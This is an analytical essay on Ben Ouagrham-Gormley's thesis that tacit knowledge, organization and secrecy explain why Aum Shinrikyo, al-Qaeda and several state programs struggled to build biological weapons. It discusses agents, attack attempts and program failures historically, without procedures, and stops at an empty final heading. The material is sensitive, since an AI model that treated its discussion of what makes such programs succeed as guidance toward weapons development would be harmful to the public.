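# Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on why Aum Shinrikyo and other non-state groups failed to build biological weapons

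## Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account of why biological weapons are hard to build

Biological weapons use bacteria, viruses or toxins against people, animals or crops. The Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1975, forbids states to develop or keep them, but it doesn't provide for inspections, and most of the equipment a weapons program would use is also used in medicine and industry. In the essay collection *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues cite a survey of the 44 countries suspected since 1915 of having a biological weapons program; 23 had one or probably did. A few non-state groups have also tried to build these weapons. The best known is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that spent years and millions of dollars on botulinum toxin and anthrax but harmed nobody with them.

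Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons proliferation at George Mason University, has spent much of her career studying why efforts to build biological weapons go badly. She argues that organisms, equipment and scientific papers are fairly easy to get, but the skill to use them is not. People acquire that skill slowly, mostly from one another, and only in organizations that let them work together. A program that has to stay hidden usually makes it hard for people to do so.

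### Her sources

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley trained as an economist in Paris, where she first encountered the idea that much useful knowledge is never written down, so firms lose money when an experienced employee leaves without training a successor. She later directed research for two years at the Almaty office of an American nonproliferation center, according to *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley*, her George Mason University profile page. She and a colleague then recorded an oral history of the American and Soviet weapons programs, interviewing technicians, production and testing staff, managers and administrators as well as scientists. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) set out her argument in *Barriers to bioweapons*, an article in *International Security*, and extended it two years later in a book of the same title, which compares the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programs with Aum's. Nolan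 (2016), in *Exploiting the Challenges to Bioweapons Development*, a review of the book, credits her with using newly declassified archival material as well as the interviews.

On the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recalled asking a Russian veteran whether a terrorist group could make an anthrax weapon. He replied that of course it could. She then asked him to go through the work stage by stage. At every stage he thought of something the group would need to know or a specialist it would have to find, and he ended by conceding that it was not so simple. She said American veterans changed their minds in the same way.

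The story illustrates well how experts forget what they know. But it is also testimony, given long after the events by people who may have had reasons to stress how demanding their work was. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel, another scholar of biological weapons, put some of the interviews on a public website, the Anthrax Diaries. Their grant ran out before they could post the rest, so other researchers can check only part of the record.

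### Three misconceptions

She opens her book by criticizing three beliefs that she thinks make officials overestimate the threat. One is that biological weapons can be assessed in the same way as nuclear weapons. A nuclear bomb requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes large, expensive plants that are hard to hide, so analysts track materials. When they applied the same approach to biology, they found no such barrier at the start, because the organisms exist in nature and the equipment is sold openly. They concluded that biological weapons must be cheap and easy to make.

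Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the barrier comes later, in the years people spend learning to work with living things, which mutate and react to how they are handled. Experience with one organism helps little with the next, so a group that fails with one and switches to another has to start over. Veterans of the American program, which recruited from leading universities, told her that they needed about two decades to understand the agents they worked with. She notes that a civilian physicist takes five to ten years to become a weapons physicist, and she does not say that nuclear weapons are easier to build. But a nuclear program faces two barriers, material and knowledge, and outsiders can at least see the first.

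American intelligence officials have repeated since the mid-1980s that biological weapons are easy to make. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea that this error has lasted partly because nobody is in a position to correct it. The United States still employs nuclear weapons designers who can say what is feasible, but it closed its biological weapons program in 1969.

Another of the three beliefs is that a written record is enough to repeat past work. Here she relies on the distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge, which comes from economics and the sociology of science. Explicit knowledge is what people can write down and pass on in papers, protocols and designs. Tacit knowledge is skill that comes with practice, is hard or impossible to put into words, and usually passes between people who work side by side. Nolan gives the standard comparison to riding a bicycle, which nobody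 learns from a manual.

A case from civilian science shows how large the gap can be. In 2010 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute in Maryland reported that they had made a self-replicating bacterial cell with a synthetic genome. Their article described their trouble with one step in two sentences. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye (2014), in *Restricted Science*, drew on interviews with the team and found that the step had failed for two years, until the scientist responsible asked to be moved to another project. When a colleague later sat beside her and did the same procedure with the same reagents, she got about 2,000 successes and he got 20, though he thought he was copying her exactly.

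The same article cites the drug company Amgen, which could not reproduce 89 percent of the findings from 53 major cancer papers. That figure is weaker support than it looks, since a result can also fail to replicate because it was wrong.

Sometimes scientists lack only the confidence that a thing can be done. During the Cold War, Soviet physicists published measurements of sapphire crystal quality that Western laboratories could not match, and some Western scientists assumed they had invented them. After the Soviet Union collapsed, one of the Soviet scientists visited a British laboratory and showed his hosts the trick of greasing the thread that held the crystal with oil from human skin instead of animal fat. Even then, by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account, the British needed about a year of practice to get the same results.

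She adds a further category, communal knowledge, which is spread across a team so that no single member has all of it. This category changed her mind about the Western policy, begun after 1991, of paying former Soviet weapons scientists to stay at their old institutes so that they would not sell their skills abroad. She at first thought the policy sensible, but after studying how particular institutes had worked, she decided that it depended on the institute. The policy did little harm where knowledge was mostly personal, but where it was mostly communal, the money kept together the teams that could have built a weapon again.

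The last of the three beliefs is that new technology removes the need for skill, an idea known as deskilling. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, describe it as part of a dominant narrative in policy circles that advances in biology open the field to people outside professional laboratories. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that this narrative assumes a machine gives every user the same result. One of her former students looked at the PCR machine, a common device for copying DNA, and found that it automated a single step. New tools also fail in new ways, and an inexperienced user cannot tell whether the tool or their own work is at fault. In her favorite example, Libya and Iraq both bought centrifuge technology for enriching uranium, which caused great alarm abroad, but in both countries it was later found still in its delivery crates because nobody there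 knew how to use it. She has since applied the same reasoning to artificial intelligence.

This part of her case is the most likely to become outdated. Lynn Eden, a historical sociologist at Stanford, noted in the introduction to a 2016 symposium on the book, Eden, Egert and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, that the gene-editing tool CRISPR had appeared just as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley was finishing the book, and asked whether her claims would hold for such methods. Another contributor, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, questioned her use of the Soviet failure to turn genetically engineered organisms into weapons as a sign that the technology is no shortcut. He argued that the Soviet program was a poor test of what genetic engineering could achieve under better management, because by her own account it was so badly run that it is hard to see how it produced anything.

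### Four hundred pages and a sample

The clearest illustration of the argument comes from the Soviet program. One institute had designed an anthrax weapon, and the authorities assigned a second institute to develop a way of producing it. The second institute received some 400 pages of documentation and a sample of the agent, but its staff tried for two years and failed. They then asked the designers to come and work with them. With the designers on site, the job took three more years, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

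The recipients were professionals in the same state program. They had the full written record in their own language and a sample, and they could reach the authors. Hardly any outsider could hope for such favorable conditions. If documents alone were enough to transfer the knowledge, they should have been enough here. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explains the changed result as a kind of translation. The new site had different people, equipment and habits, so the two teams had to reinvent the process instead of copying it.

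This is one case, told in a podcast interview, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a very similar one in her essay in the collection by Bertherat and colleagues. The Soviet institute Vector took on the production of a smallpox weapon. Its staff included experienced virologists and its director was a smallpox expert, but they made no progress until the scientists who had designed the weapon came to train them, and they still needed five years after that.

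Some of the delay may be due to secrecy rather than the nature of the knowledge, because the Soviet program deliberately kept its institutes apart. Both transfers eventually succeeded, but they required years of work and access to the right people, which a rich state could manage but a small group probably could not.

### What goes on inside a program, and what presses on it from outside

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley uses two sets of variables to explain why some programs get further than others. Endogenous variables are factors inside a program that affect how it creates and uses knowledge: how it divides the work, how its managers behave, and whether its people trust one another and share a technical language. Exogenous variables are outside factors, including foreign help (and whether the program knows enough to absorb it), the priority that leaders give the work, money, and location.

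Neither set of factors decides the outcome alone. The American program had good scientists who mostly shared their work openly, but about a dozen agencies influenced its direction, and it never had anyone like General Leslie Groves, who maintained political support for the wartime atomic bomb project. The Soviet program had plenty of money and high priority but wasted much of both. South Africa's leaders left their scientists free of political interference, and the program's director, Wouter Basson, used that freedom to enrich himself.

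The scheme explains past programs better than it predicts new ones. Montgomery wanted a table comparing all the cases on every variable. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answered, in her reply to Eden and colleagues, that a table might oversimplify the complex ways the variables interact. That may be true, but it leaves an analyst without a rule for identifying which combinations cause a program to fail.

### Why hiding makes it worse

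The part of her argument that matters most for terrorists concerns covertness, the need to hide a program, because they cannot work in the open at all. She argues that leaders of secret programs fear defectors and informers above all, so they appoint people they trust, who are not always competent. Iraq began with capable scientists and replaced them with loyalists, and in South Africa a dentist came to run one of the facilities because he was loyal to the program's head.

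Leaders then divide the work into compartments, so that anyone who talks can give away only a little. This also separates colleagues, so a scientist who runs into a problem may not know that somebody else in the program has already solved it, or even that this person exists. Tacit knowledge passes mainly through long, direct contact, so what one group learns does not reach the people who take over the next stage. People also discover faults late. Where leaders punish failure, people hide it. Soviet scientists falsified results, and an incompetent loyalist has a strong incentive to add more secrecy to cover his own mistakes.

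The best evidence for this comes from changes within single programs, because they leave fewer other explanations open than a comparison between countries such as Iraq and the United States. When the Soviet government needed an innovation or more production, it occasionally relaxed its restrictions and let scientists talk more freely, and Nolan reports that results measurably improved in those periods. The American program had no treaty violation to conceal, but it ran into similar trouble in its early years, when it was heavily classified.

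The host of Hear This Idea raised an objection that she only partly answered. Those who have tried to build these weapons in secret were mostly dictatorships and a cult, which tend to be badly run whether or not they are hiding. If bad management was the real cause of their failures, a better-managed group might do better under the same secrecy. She replied that secrecy leads even a program that starts with competent people to favor loyalists, and that none of these groups had the right expertise to begin with. But when the political scientist Jacques Hymans asked how the Soviet program had achieved anything despite being so dysfunctional, she answered that some facility directors and politicians had gotten around its structure. Her answer implies that able managers can offset part of the damage, at least when they have a superpower's resources.

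She also argues that one merit of the Biological Weapons Convention is that it drove weapons programs underground, because programs work less well in secret. Critics complain that the treaty merely hid the programs.

### What she counts as success

All these judgments of success and failure depend on her definition of a working weapon as one that "when delivered can produce mass casualty effects, not simply highly localized contamination." A lethal organism in a laboratory does not meet this standard. The program must also have produced the agent in quantity and have a means of delivery that does not destroy it. She put the definition in a footnote near the start of the book and later admitted that it should have been in the main text.

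Only the United States and the Soviet Union succeeded by that definition, and neither got what it wanted. The American program ran for 27 years, cost an estimated $700 million and left a small arsenal of bombs that the military found unsatisfactory. The Soviet program lasted about 60 years and cost billions. It made weapons from familiar agents but failed with the engineered agents it pursued in its last two decades. Iraq never had a working weapon, and South Africa and Aum failed at earlier stages. The book closely examines only four of the 23 known or probable state programs, so the claim that no other state succeeded goes beyond her case studies. The definition also deliberately excludes small attacks, a choice other scholars have disputed.

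## Aum Shinrikyo's failed work on botulinum toxin and anthrax

Aum Shinrikyo's program is the only one of the five in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book that was run by a non-state group. Aum had advantages few such groups have had, including money, educated recruits and years of little police attention. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wrote in 2016 that the group's organization, resources and stable surroundings made it operate more like a state than most terrorist groups do.

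### From a yoga studio to the subway attack

Shoko Asahara, a partly blind acupuncturist born Chizuo Matsumoto, opened a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s and turned it into a religious movement. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, as well as offices in the United States, Germany and Russia, according to the nonproliferation scholar Philipp Bleek in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (2021), a blogger's summary of an article by the terrorism researcher William Rosenau, estimates the movement's wealth at $300 million to $1 billion, while lecture notes from the University of Pittsburgh put it at about $1.5 billion.

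Asahara began predicting an apocalypse in 1985. At first he taught that he and his followers could avert it, later that they alone would survive it, and finally that they should bring it on. The group's violence also grew gradually. In late 1988 a follower drowned by accident during a ritual, and Asahara had the body burned in secret. Members then killed the dead man's best friend, who wanted to leave the group. They also killed a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son. While planning the lawyer's murder, Asahara asked his disciples what the most potent poison was, and one answered botulinum. They killed the lawyer by other means, but Asahara seems to have kept botulinum in mind.

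In February 1990, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, the cult ran candidates for parliament. It spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes. Bleek thinks this humiliation shifted the cult's aim from surviving the apocalypse to starting it. Asahara ordered his followers to make botulinum toxin, and within months they were releasing the resulting liquid near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament building, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religious group. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities noticed nothing. Members who accidentally exposed themselves did not fall ill either, including one who slipped into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned.

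In the fall of 1990, police arrested three of the cult's leaders for buying land fraudulently. The police did not know that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on that land, but its leaders expected a raid and dismantled their chemical and biological facilities.

The biological work resumed in 1992, this time on anthrax. Bleek found no outside event that explains the timing and attributes it to Asahara's whims. In 1993 members released material in Tokyo, at first from a building in a residential neighborhood. Neighbors complained about the smell, and police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later. Some birds and pets nearby reportedly died, though it is unclear whether the material killed them. It apparently harmed no people, including members who had inhaled it. The cult also went back to botulinum toxin, again without effect.

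The cult's plan had included chemical weapons since 1990, and it succeeded with these. It released the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway on March 20, 1995. The two attacks killed 20 people and made thousands ill, according to *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news account posted by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. By the time of the attacks, Asahara had come to suspect that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick.

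### How much anyone knows

Scholars agree that Aum's biological material was harmless, but they disagree about why, and the record is poor. In *Aum Shinrikyo's efforts to produce biological weapons*, the arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg (1999) reviewed every allegation about the cult's biological work and concluded that each effort had either failed or never existed. He also traced how writers had copied false stories from one another. The belief that Aum had made and spread toxic agents had already shaped policy, and it was largely why officials in Washington had been worrying about biological terrorism since 1995.

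Japanese investigators had concentrated on the cult's chemical program, because that was the one that had killed people, and apparently no one had questioned the key members in detail about the biological one. Better information came only with *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), which drew on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult, some of whom were on death row. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, led the project, and Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) published a second edition.

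The interviews by Danzig's team are the closest thing to inside testimony, but they record prisoners' memories of events about two decades earlier, and on several technical points the team could offer only a plausible guess. Bleek worked on the early stages of Danzig's project and relies on it heavily, so his agreement with Danzig is not independent confirmation. The sources also disagree about the order of events. Bleek says the cult returned to botulinum toxin in 1993 after anthrax had failed. The summary of Rosenau's article places a botulinum attempt in June 1993, before the cult turned to anthrax, and another in March 1995, which failed because the member responsible sabotaged it.

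Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed veterans of the American and Soviet bioweapons programs herself, but her account of Aum relies much more on other people's findings.

### Her explanation

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book puts the biological effort at six years and about $10 million. Rosenau counts four years, but any figure depends on how one treats the long break after the arrests. Either way, the cult had time, and the money was a small part of its wealth. Her 2012 article argues that intangible factors hampered Aum in the same way they had hampered the large state programs.

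Ben Ouagrham-Gormley blames the cult's failures, which came at several stages, on much the same faults she finds in Iraq and South Africa. The cult valued loyalty over competence, fear and violence drove decisions, and its leader had little idea of what was feasible. Philip Egert, who reviewed the book in the 2016 symposium, reported her view that these faults did more damage in Aum because the cult had no state support.

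Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes Aum's failure partly to having to start learning over with each new agent. The cult changed agents at least twice, going from botulinum toxin to anthrax and back. It was also distracted by other projects. In October 1992 members tried to get samples of the Ebola virus, and at other times the cult studied plasma guns and earthquake machines and bought land in Australia where it hoped to find uranium.

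Egert recounts from the book that the cult also lost tacit knowledge when it had to move its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons, much as the American and Soviet programs did when they transferred work between sites.

The parallel with the Soviet institutes is weaker than it looks, because they had a finished design to reproduce and nothing suggests that Aum ever did. The move and the changes of agent may well have kept Aum's members from learning, but they could hardly have taken away an ability the group had not acquired. The first botulinum effort also ended at least partly because of the police, so Aum did not later switch to anthrax simply because its scientists gave up on a difficult organism.

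### What the staff knew

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea that the people involved in Aum's biological program had "absolutely no expertise in biology." She immediately added that she thought the head of the program had some, but in an area that did not apply to the agents he had chosen.

Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons team was well educated by the standards of most terrorist groups. According to Bleek, the program's head, Seiichi Endo, had studied agricultural and veterinary medicine as an undergraduate and gone on to doctoral study in virology. Another senior member was a medical doctor.

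But Endo's training was in viruses, and both anthrax and botulinum toxin come from bacteria. Bleek writes that Endo was not a microbiologist and lacked tacit knowledge of how to work with bacteria. When Danzig presented the report in 2011, he said, "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab." According to the Pittsburgh lecture notes, many of the cult's recruits were scientists and engineers, but most were young and inexperienced.

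So the shortage was probably of practical experience more than schooling, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's theory would predict. Even the experienced virologists at Vector, who were working on a virus, had needed training from a weapon's designers, and Endo had nobody like that to learn from.

Explaining Aum's failure by a lack of tacit knowledge risks circular reasoning, because outsiders usually infer tacit knowledge from results. If the only evidence that a program's staff lacked it is that the program failed, the lack cannot explain the failure. Endo's education reduces this risk, because it is known from his biography and not from the program's outcome, and it shows that his training did not fit the task. Nobody can tell from the record how much better a trained bacteriologist would have done in the same cult.

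### Too many causes

Bleek calls the failure "over determined," meaning that it had more than one sufficient cause. Had the cult overcome one obstacle, he argues, another would very probably have stopped it. This makes the case hard to use as evidence for any particular theory. To show that missing tacit knowledge caused the failure, one would want a similar group that had the knowledge and succeeded, or at least signs that Aum would have succeeded with it, but neither exists.

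Bleek also thinks that the cult's trouble had as much to do with bungling as with the inherent difficulty of the task, and he warns that a later group might be less inept. He thinks the most likely explanation is that the cult never had a harmful agent. This fits somewhat awkwardly with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that the organisms are fairly easy to get. She could reply that it takes skill to know what one has, and that secrecy narrowed the cult's choices, since its members avoided ordinary scientific channels for fear of being traced. Both replies are reasonable, but they make the line between material and knowledge barriers less sharp than it is in her comparison with nuclear weapons.

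Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, puts more weight on the kind of organization Aum was. He thinks cults may be the groups least suited to such demanding work, because a paranoid, violent atmosphere full of fantasy is bad for scientific judgment. Details in the blogger's summary of his article support this view. The cult's scientists ate badly, slept too little and regularly took LSD, and its leaders kept discipline with beatings and confinement. They also interrupted the main project to pursue other ideas, including a laser weapon.

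Former members told Danzig's team that the cult's senior figures did much of the weapons work themselves, even driving the trucks. This kept the secret among a few people already implicated in serious crimes, but those people were competing for Asahara's favor and exaggerated the progress of their own projects to win it. Danzig also thought fear of the police set the work back, according to CNAS. Japanese police were remarkably lax about the cult, but their occasional actions led it to shelve its weapons programs several times.

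Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account is consistent with almost all of this, since she expects false reporting, loyalty and fear of discovery in a covert program. Rosenau's explanation differs from hers mainly in what it implies for other groups. A sober group could avoid Aum's trouble if LSD and a deluded leader caused it, but no terrorist group could if the cause was secrecy.

### The same cult made sarin

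Aum's chemical program is the closest thing to a control in this case. The chemists served the same leader as the biologists, drew on the same funds and had to keep the same secrets, and the arrests of 1990 interrupted their work too. They still made a nerve agent that killed people on more than one occasion, which suggests that bad organization alone does not explain the biologists' failure.

Danzig attributes the difference to the nature of the work. He said a properly trained chemist can follow the recipe with familiar materials, whereas working with bacteria requires a feel that comes from handling them. Bleek likewise concludes that isolating living organisms and keeping them alive depends more on specialized tacit knowledge than making chemical weapons does. The contrast between Aum's chemical and biological work is good evidence for one of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's central claims, that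 working with living things is difficult in its own way. It is better evidence than the biological failure alone, because so much else was the same in both efforts.

Jacques Hymans, in his review of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, wrote that the states and groups that most want weapons of mass destruction are the least likely to succeed because they abuse the norms of scientific professionalism. Aum abused those norms about as thoroughly as anyone has, but its chemists still produced sarin. This counts against any account that relies on organization alone, including the strongest reading of Rosenau's.

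Her argument about secrecy still holds in a more limited form. She told Hear This Idea that barriers between colleagues also slow chemical and nuclear programs, but hurt biological programs most because these depend most on knowledge. If so, secrecy should have hindered Aum's biologists more than its chemists, which is consistent with the outcome.

The comparison isn't clean, though, because the two programs differed in how well their staff fitted the work as well as in the material they worked with. Danzig's remark about recipes applied to people who are "appropriately trained," and the man in charge of the biology was not. The 2011 report also partly attributes the chemists' success to how readily they could buy what they needed on the open market. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks analysts rely too much on explanations based on materials, like this one. The chemical program had failures too.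 The cult made small amounts of several other chemical agents and tried to assassinate people with some of them, but according to Bleek those attempts consistently failed.

### Was Aum run like the Soviet Union?

Ouagrham-Gormley writes that Iraq, South Africa and Aum "selected organizational and managerial models similar to those of the Soviet Union" without having the Soviet Union's scientific tradition. Hymans found this plausible but suspected that she had gone too far in treating the Soviet, Iraqi and Aum styles of management as the same. The Soviet program did produce weapons, so if its management was the same as Aum's, the scientific tradition alone would have to explain their different results.

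Hymans suggested that the Soviet program's size and disorder, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley treats as handicaps, may have protected its scientists by letting them work where Moscow could not watch everything they did. Scientists in the smaller Iraqi program could not escape Saddam Hussein's scrutiny. Hymans did not extend the argument to Aum, but it fits the cult even better. About a dozen people around Asahara carried out its most serious crimes and reported to him, so none of them had the freedom of an institute director a thousand miles from Moscow.

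Ben Ouagrham-Gormley said autonomy does not explain the difference, because the KGB, the Communist Party and the trade unions had representatives in every Soviet facility, while South Africa's program was left alone and still failed. She repeated that the factors act together, and added that their combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects.

Her reply covers the Soviet Union, Iraq and South Africa but not Aum's management, so this part of the objection still stands. A religious sect whose founder personally ordered killings was a different kind of organization from a Soviet ministry, even if both kept secrets and rewarded loyalty. The idea that factors combine does help explain why Aum could make sarin, however. Management that chemists could work around may have been ruinous for people trying to learn bacteriology without a teacher. But she did not specify in advance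 which combinations would be fatal, and nobody can tell from one cult and two programs how much of the failure was due to the bacteria and how much to Asahara.

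## Al-Qaeda, the Rajneeshees and the 2001 anthrax letters

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book has no case study of al-Qaeda, the jihadist network behind the attacks of September 11, 2001. It mentions the group near the end, in a discussion of what governments say publicly about biological weapons. As Philip Egert recounts in the symposium by Eden and colleagues, she quotes Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, who wrote that al-Qaeda noticed these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern about how simple they were to make.

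Shoko Asahara, by contrast, came to suspect after years of failure that the Americans had exaggerated how easy the weapons were to make so that groups like his would waste time on them. Bleek doubts that the US government did this deliberately. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley takes the two men's remarks as evidence that careless warnings about biological weapons can encourage terrorists to pursue them. Zawahiri's remark is better evidence of this, because Asahara's interest in botulinum seems to have begun with a disciple's answer to a question about poisons.

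Zawahiri's words come from a private message of April 1999, found on a computer that an American reporter bought in Kabul after the Taliban fell. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna suggest in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* that he was thinking of William Cohen, the US defense secretary, who held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television in 1997 to show how little anthrax it would take to devastate Washington. George Tenet, who ran the CIA at the time, instead traced al-Qaeda's interest to Aum's sarin attack on the Tokyo subway. Both explanations could be true. Zawahiri had no reason to support Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's theory, but his message is only one man's report on a book he had just read.

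### How far al-Qaeda got

In the same message Zawahiri wrote that finding a specialist would be the fastest, safest and cheapest approach, so he at least understood that he needed people as well as books. The project began in May 1999 under the code name "Yogurt," with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, compared with the about $10 million that Aum had spent.

The first specialist was Abdur Rauf Ahmed, a Pakistani microbiologist. He traveled in Europe for the group and wrote to Zawahiri that he had failed to get a harmful strain of anthrax and needed more money. Zawahiri, unhappy with his results and his attitude, dropped him in 2000. Al-Qaeda found his replacement, Yazid Sufaat, through an allied group in Southeast Asia. Sufaat was a former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree from a California university. He worked in Kandahar until the American-led invasion of October 2001 forced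 al-Qaeda to abandon the laboratory. He fled to Pakistan and then Indonesia, where he asked a scientist related to one of the allied group's leaders to help him start again. The man refused, and Malaysian police arrested Sufaat that December. Outsiders cannot check the parts of this story that Pita and Gunaratna got from intelligence officers involved in the arrests and debriefings.

The main official account is the WMD Commission's *Case Study* of 2005, part of a wider inquiry into American intelligence on weapons of mass destruction. The commission found that al-Qaeda's biological program had been extensive and well organized, with several sites in Afghanistan, and further along than analysts had believed before the war. Some reports indicated that the group had the equipment for "limited, basic production" of an agent the commission would not name, but the commission said questions remained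 about their reliability. It also judged that analysts had been right to think al-Qaeda had little ability to cause mass casualties with such weapons.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accuses American intelligence of exaggerating biological programs, but it underestimated the size of al-Qaeda's effort. One counterterrorism official told the commission that the agencies had "entirely missed" it and might never have known without a few pieces of paper found in Afghanistan. In 2000 some specialists in state weapons programs had thought terrorism analysts were overrating the threat, partly because Afghanistan lacked the infrastructure for it.

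### Lack of skill or lack of time

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea that terrorist groups have usually been "completely unsuccessful" with biological weapons, which she attributes to their lack of knowledge. Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, argues that al-Qaeda had the ambition and even the technical ability, but that American pressure stopped it. She quotes Michael Morell, a former acting head of the CIA, who credited the absence of further al-Qaeda attacks on the United States mainly to the government, particularly his own agency and the NSA. Harmouch runs a consultancy that advises governments on terrorism, so neither she nor Morell is disinterested. She also states as fact that Ahmed and Sufaat obtained anthrax strains, although Ahmed wrote in his letters that he had not, and the commission left the matter open.

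The short duration of al-Qaeda's program supports Harmouch's argument better than the claim about ability does. The program lasted little more than two years, far less time than Soviet and American weapons scientists needed to develop their expertise. By Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's own reasoning, nobody should have expected al-Qaeda to have a weapon by October 2001, however gifted its staff, and it is impossible to know what they would have managed in ten years.

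Still, the program was in trouble well before the invasion. Its leaders had dismissed one scientist and replaced him with a less trained man, and recruiting went no better afterward. These staffing problems fit Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account. Ahmed's complaints fit it less well, because they were about money and a strain he could not get, and she counts materials among the easier things to obtain. As with Aum, the record shows a group stuck at a stage she expects to be relatively easy.

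The two explanations also overlap, because an invasion stops the steady collaboration that builds skill. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's last chapter recommends disrupting programs through inspections, police operations and even spreading distrust among their staff. She could accept that American forces ended al-Qaeda's effort and still maintain that it was short of skill when they arrived. She and Harmouch do disagree about secrecy. Harmouch quotes Rolf Mowatt-Larssen calling the program "highly compartmentalized." Mowatt-Larssen, who led the CIA's task force on the subject, meant this as a sign of professionalism, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would see it as a handicap.

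### Whether to tell them it is hard

The first of the four policy recommendations in her final chapter is that governments explain how much knowledge and organization these weapons demand, which she argues might deter some groups from trying. Officials have mostly done the opposite. In 2008 another American commission predicted that terrorists would probably use a weapon of mass destruction, most likely a biological one, by 2013. In *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, a 2015 review of her book, Adalja admits that he had often given lectures with a similar message. Listeners almost always asked him why nobody had carried out a large attack if the weapons were so easy to make, and he seldom had an answer that satisfied him.

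Alexander Montgomery agreed with her that building biological weapons is difficult but questioned her advice. He asked in the symposium why hostile groups should not be left to waste their effort on such hard work instead of turning to something more efficient. Their attempts, he added, would also reveal their intentions. He recalled that American officials let Iran buy lasers in the late 1970s, although they knew it was exploring their use in enriching uranium, because they had concluded that the method would not work.

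In Eden and colleagues, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley firmly rejected this strategy. She replied that the weapons are illegal and that ignoring an attempt to build them would amount to encouraging it. The strategy also requires certainty that the other side cannot succeed, but two states did build these weapons, and American intelligence has a poor record of judging biological programs. She added that "what is unachievable in one context may be achievable in another," and that a group left in peace would gain the stability it needs to learn.

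Events in Afghanistan support Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on the practical point. Montgomery's approach depends on governments watching terrorists waste their effort, but the Americans grasped the extent of al-Qaeda's wasted effort only after they had invaded the country. It is less clear that her own advice would work. A leader as suspicious as Asahara might think that being told how difficult these weapons are was another trick. She also has to tell terrorists that the weapons are almost out of reach while telling governments that they are feasible enough to justify inspections and policing. Both statements can be true, but terrorists and governments will each hear what she tells the other.

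### The Rajneeshees and the meaning of success

In 1984 followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, an Indian guru with a commune in Oregon, contaminated restaurant food in a nearby town with salmonella. About 750 people fell ill, and nobody died. The group wanted to keep opponents from voting in a county election.

Egert thought the Rajneeshee case would have made an interesting addition to the book, at the other end of the scale from the Soviet program. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answered that she had left it out because the group never developed a bioweapon as she defines one, but used "a crudely disseminated toxic agent, meant for localized contamination." This is consistent with her definition, but it leaves out a non-state group that set out to make people ill with bacteria and succeeded without the kind of weapon she says is so hard to build.

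Jacques Hymans saw a broader problem with the definition, complaining that the book never says plainly when a state or group has succeeded. He thought the Biological Weapons Convention didn't help, because under it, whether an agent counts as a weapon depends on whether its owner can give a peaceful reason for having it. He wanted a rough working test like the one scholars use for nuclear weapons, which counts a country as a nuclear power from its first nuclear explosion. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley pointed him to her footnote on working weapons and added that nobody can say exactly when a biological program acquires a weapons capability, because almost everything it uses also has legitimate purposes.

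Hymans also made the more worrying argument that a weapons program can fall short of what its generals want and still be capable of a massacre, because armies ask more of a weapon than a mass murderer would. He inferred this from the 1979 anthrax leak at a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk, which killed dozens of people and, he wrote, might have killed tens of thousands with a different wind. By the book's account, the Soviet Union was then still years away from a finished anthrax weapon. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that Sverdlovsk was an accident with an agent still under development, and that an agent alone is not a weapon. Her reply explains how she classifies the case, but the accident still supports Hymans's doubt about how much comfort anyone should take from the barriers.

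Whether South Africa's program failed depends on how success is defined. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts it as a failure, but Hymans noted that its main assignment was to supply weapons for assassination, and that death squads linked to the apartheid government used them extensively. By that measure, it succeeded. All three of the smaller programs in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book failed by her definition, but if success means doing the intended harm, only two of them failed, and the Rajneeshees succeeded. Aum's biological program failed by either definition. Her definition suits someone preparing for an attack on a whole city, but it is of little use for judging whether a small group could poison a few hundred people.

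### The anthrax letters

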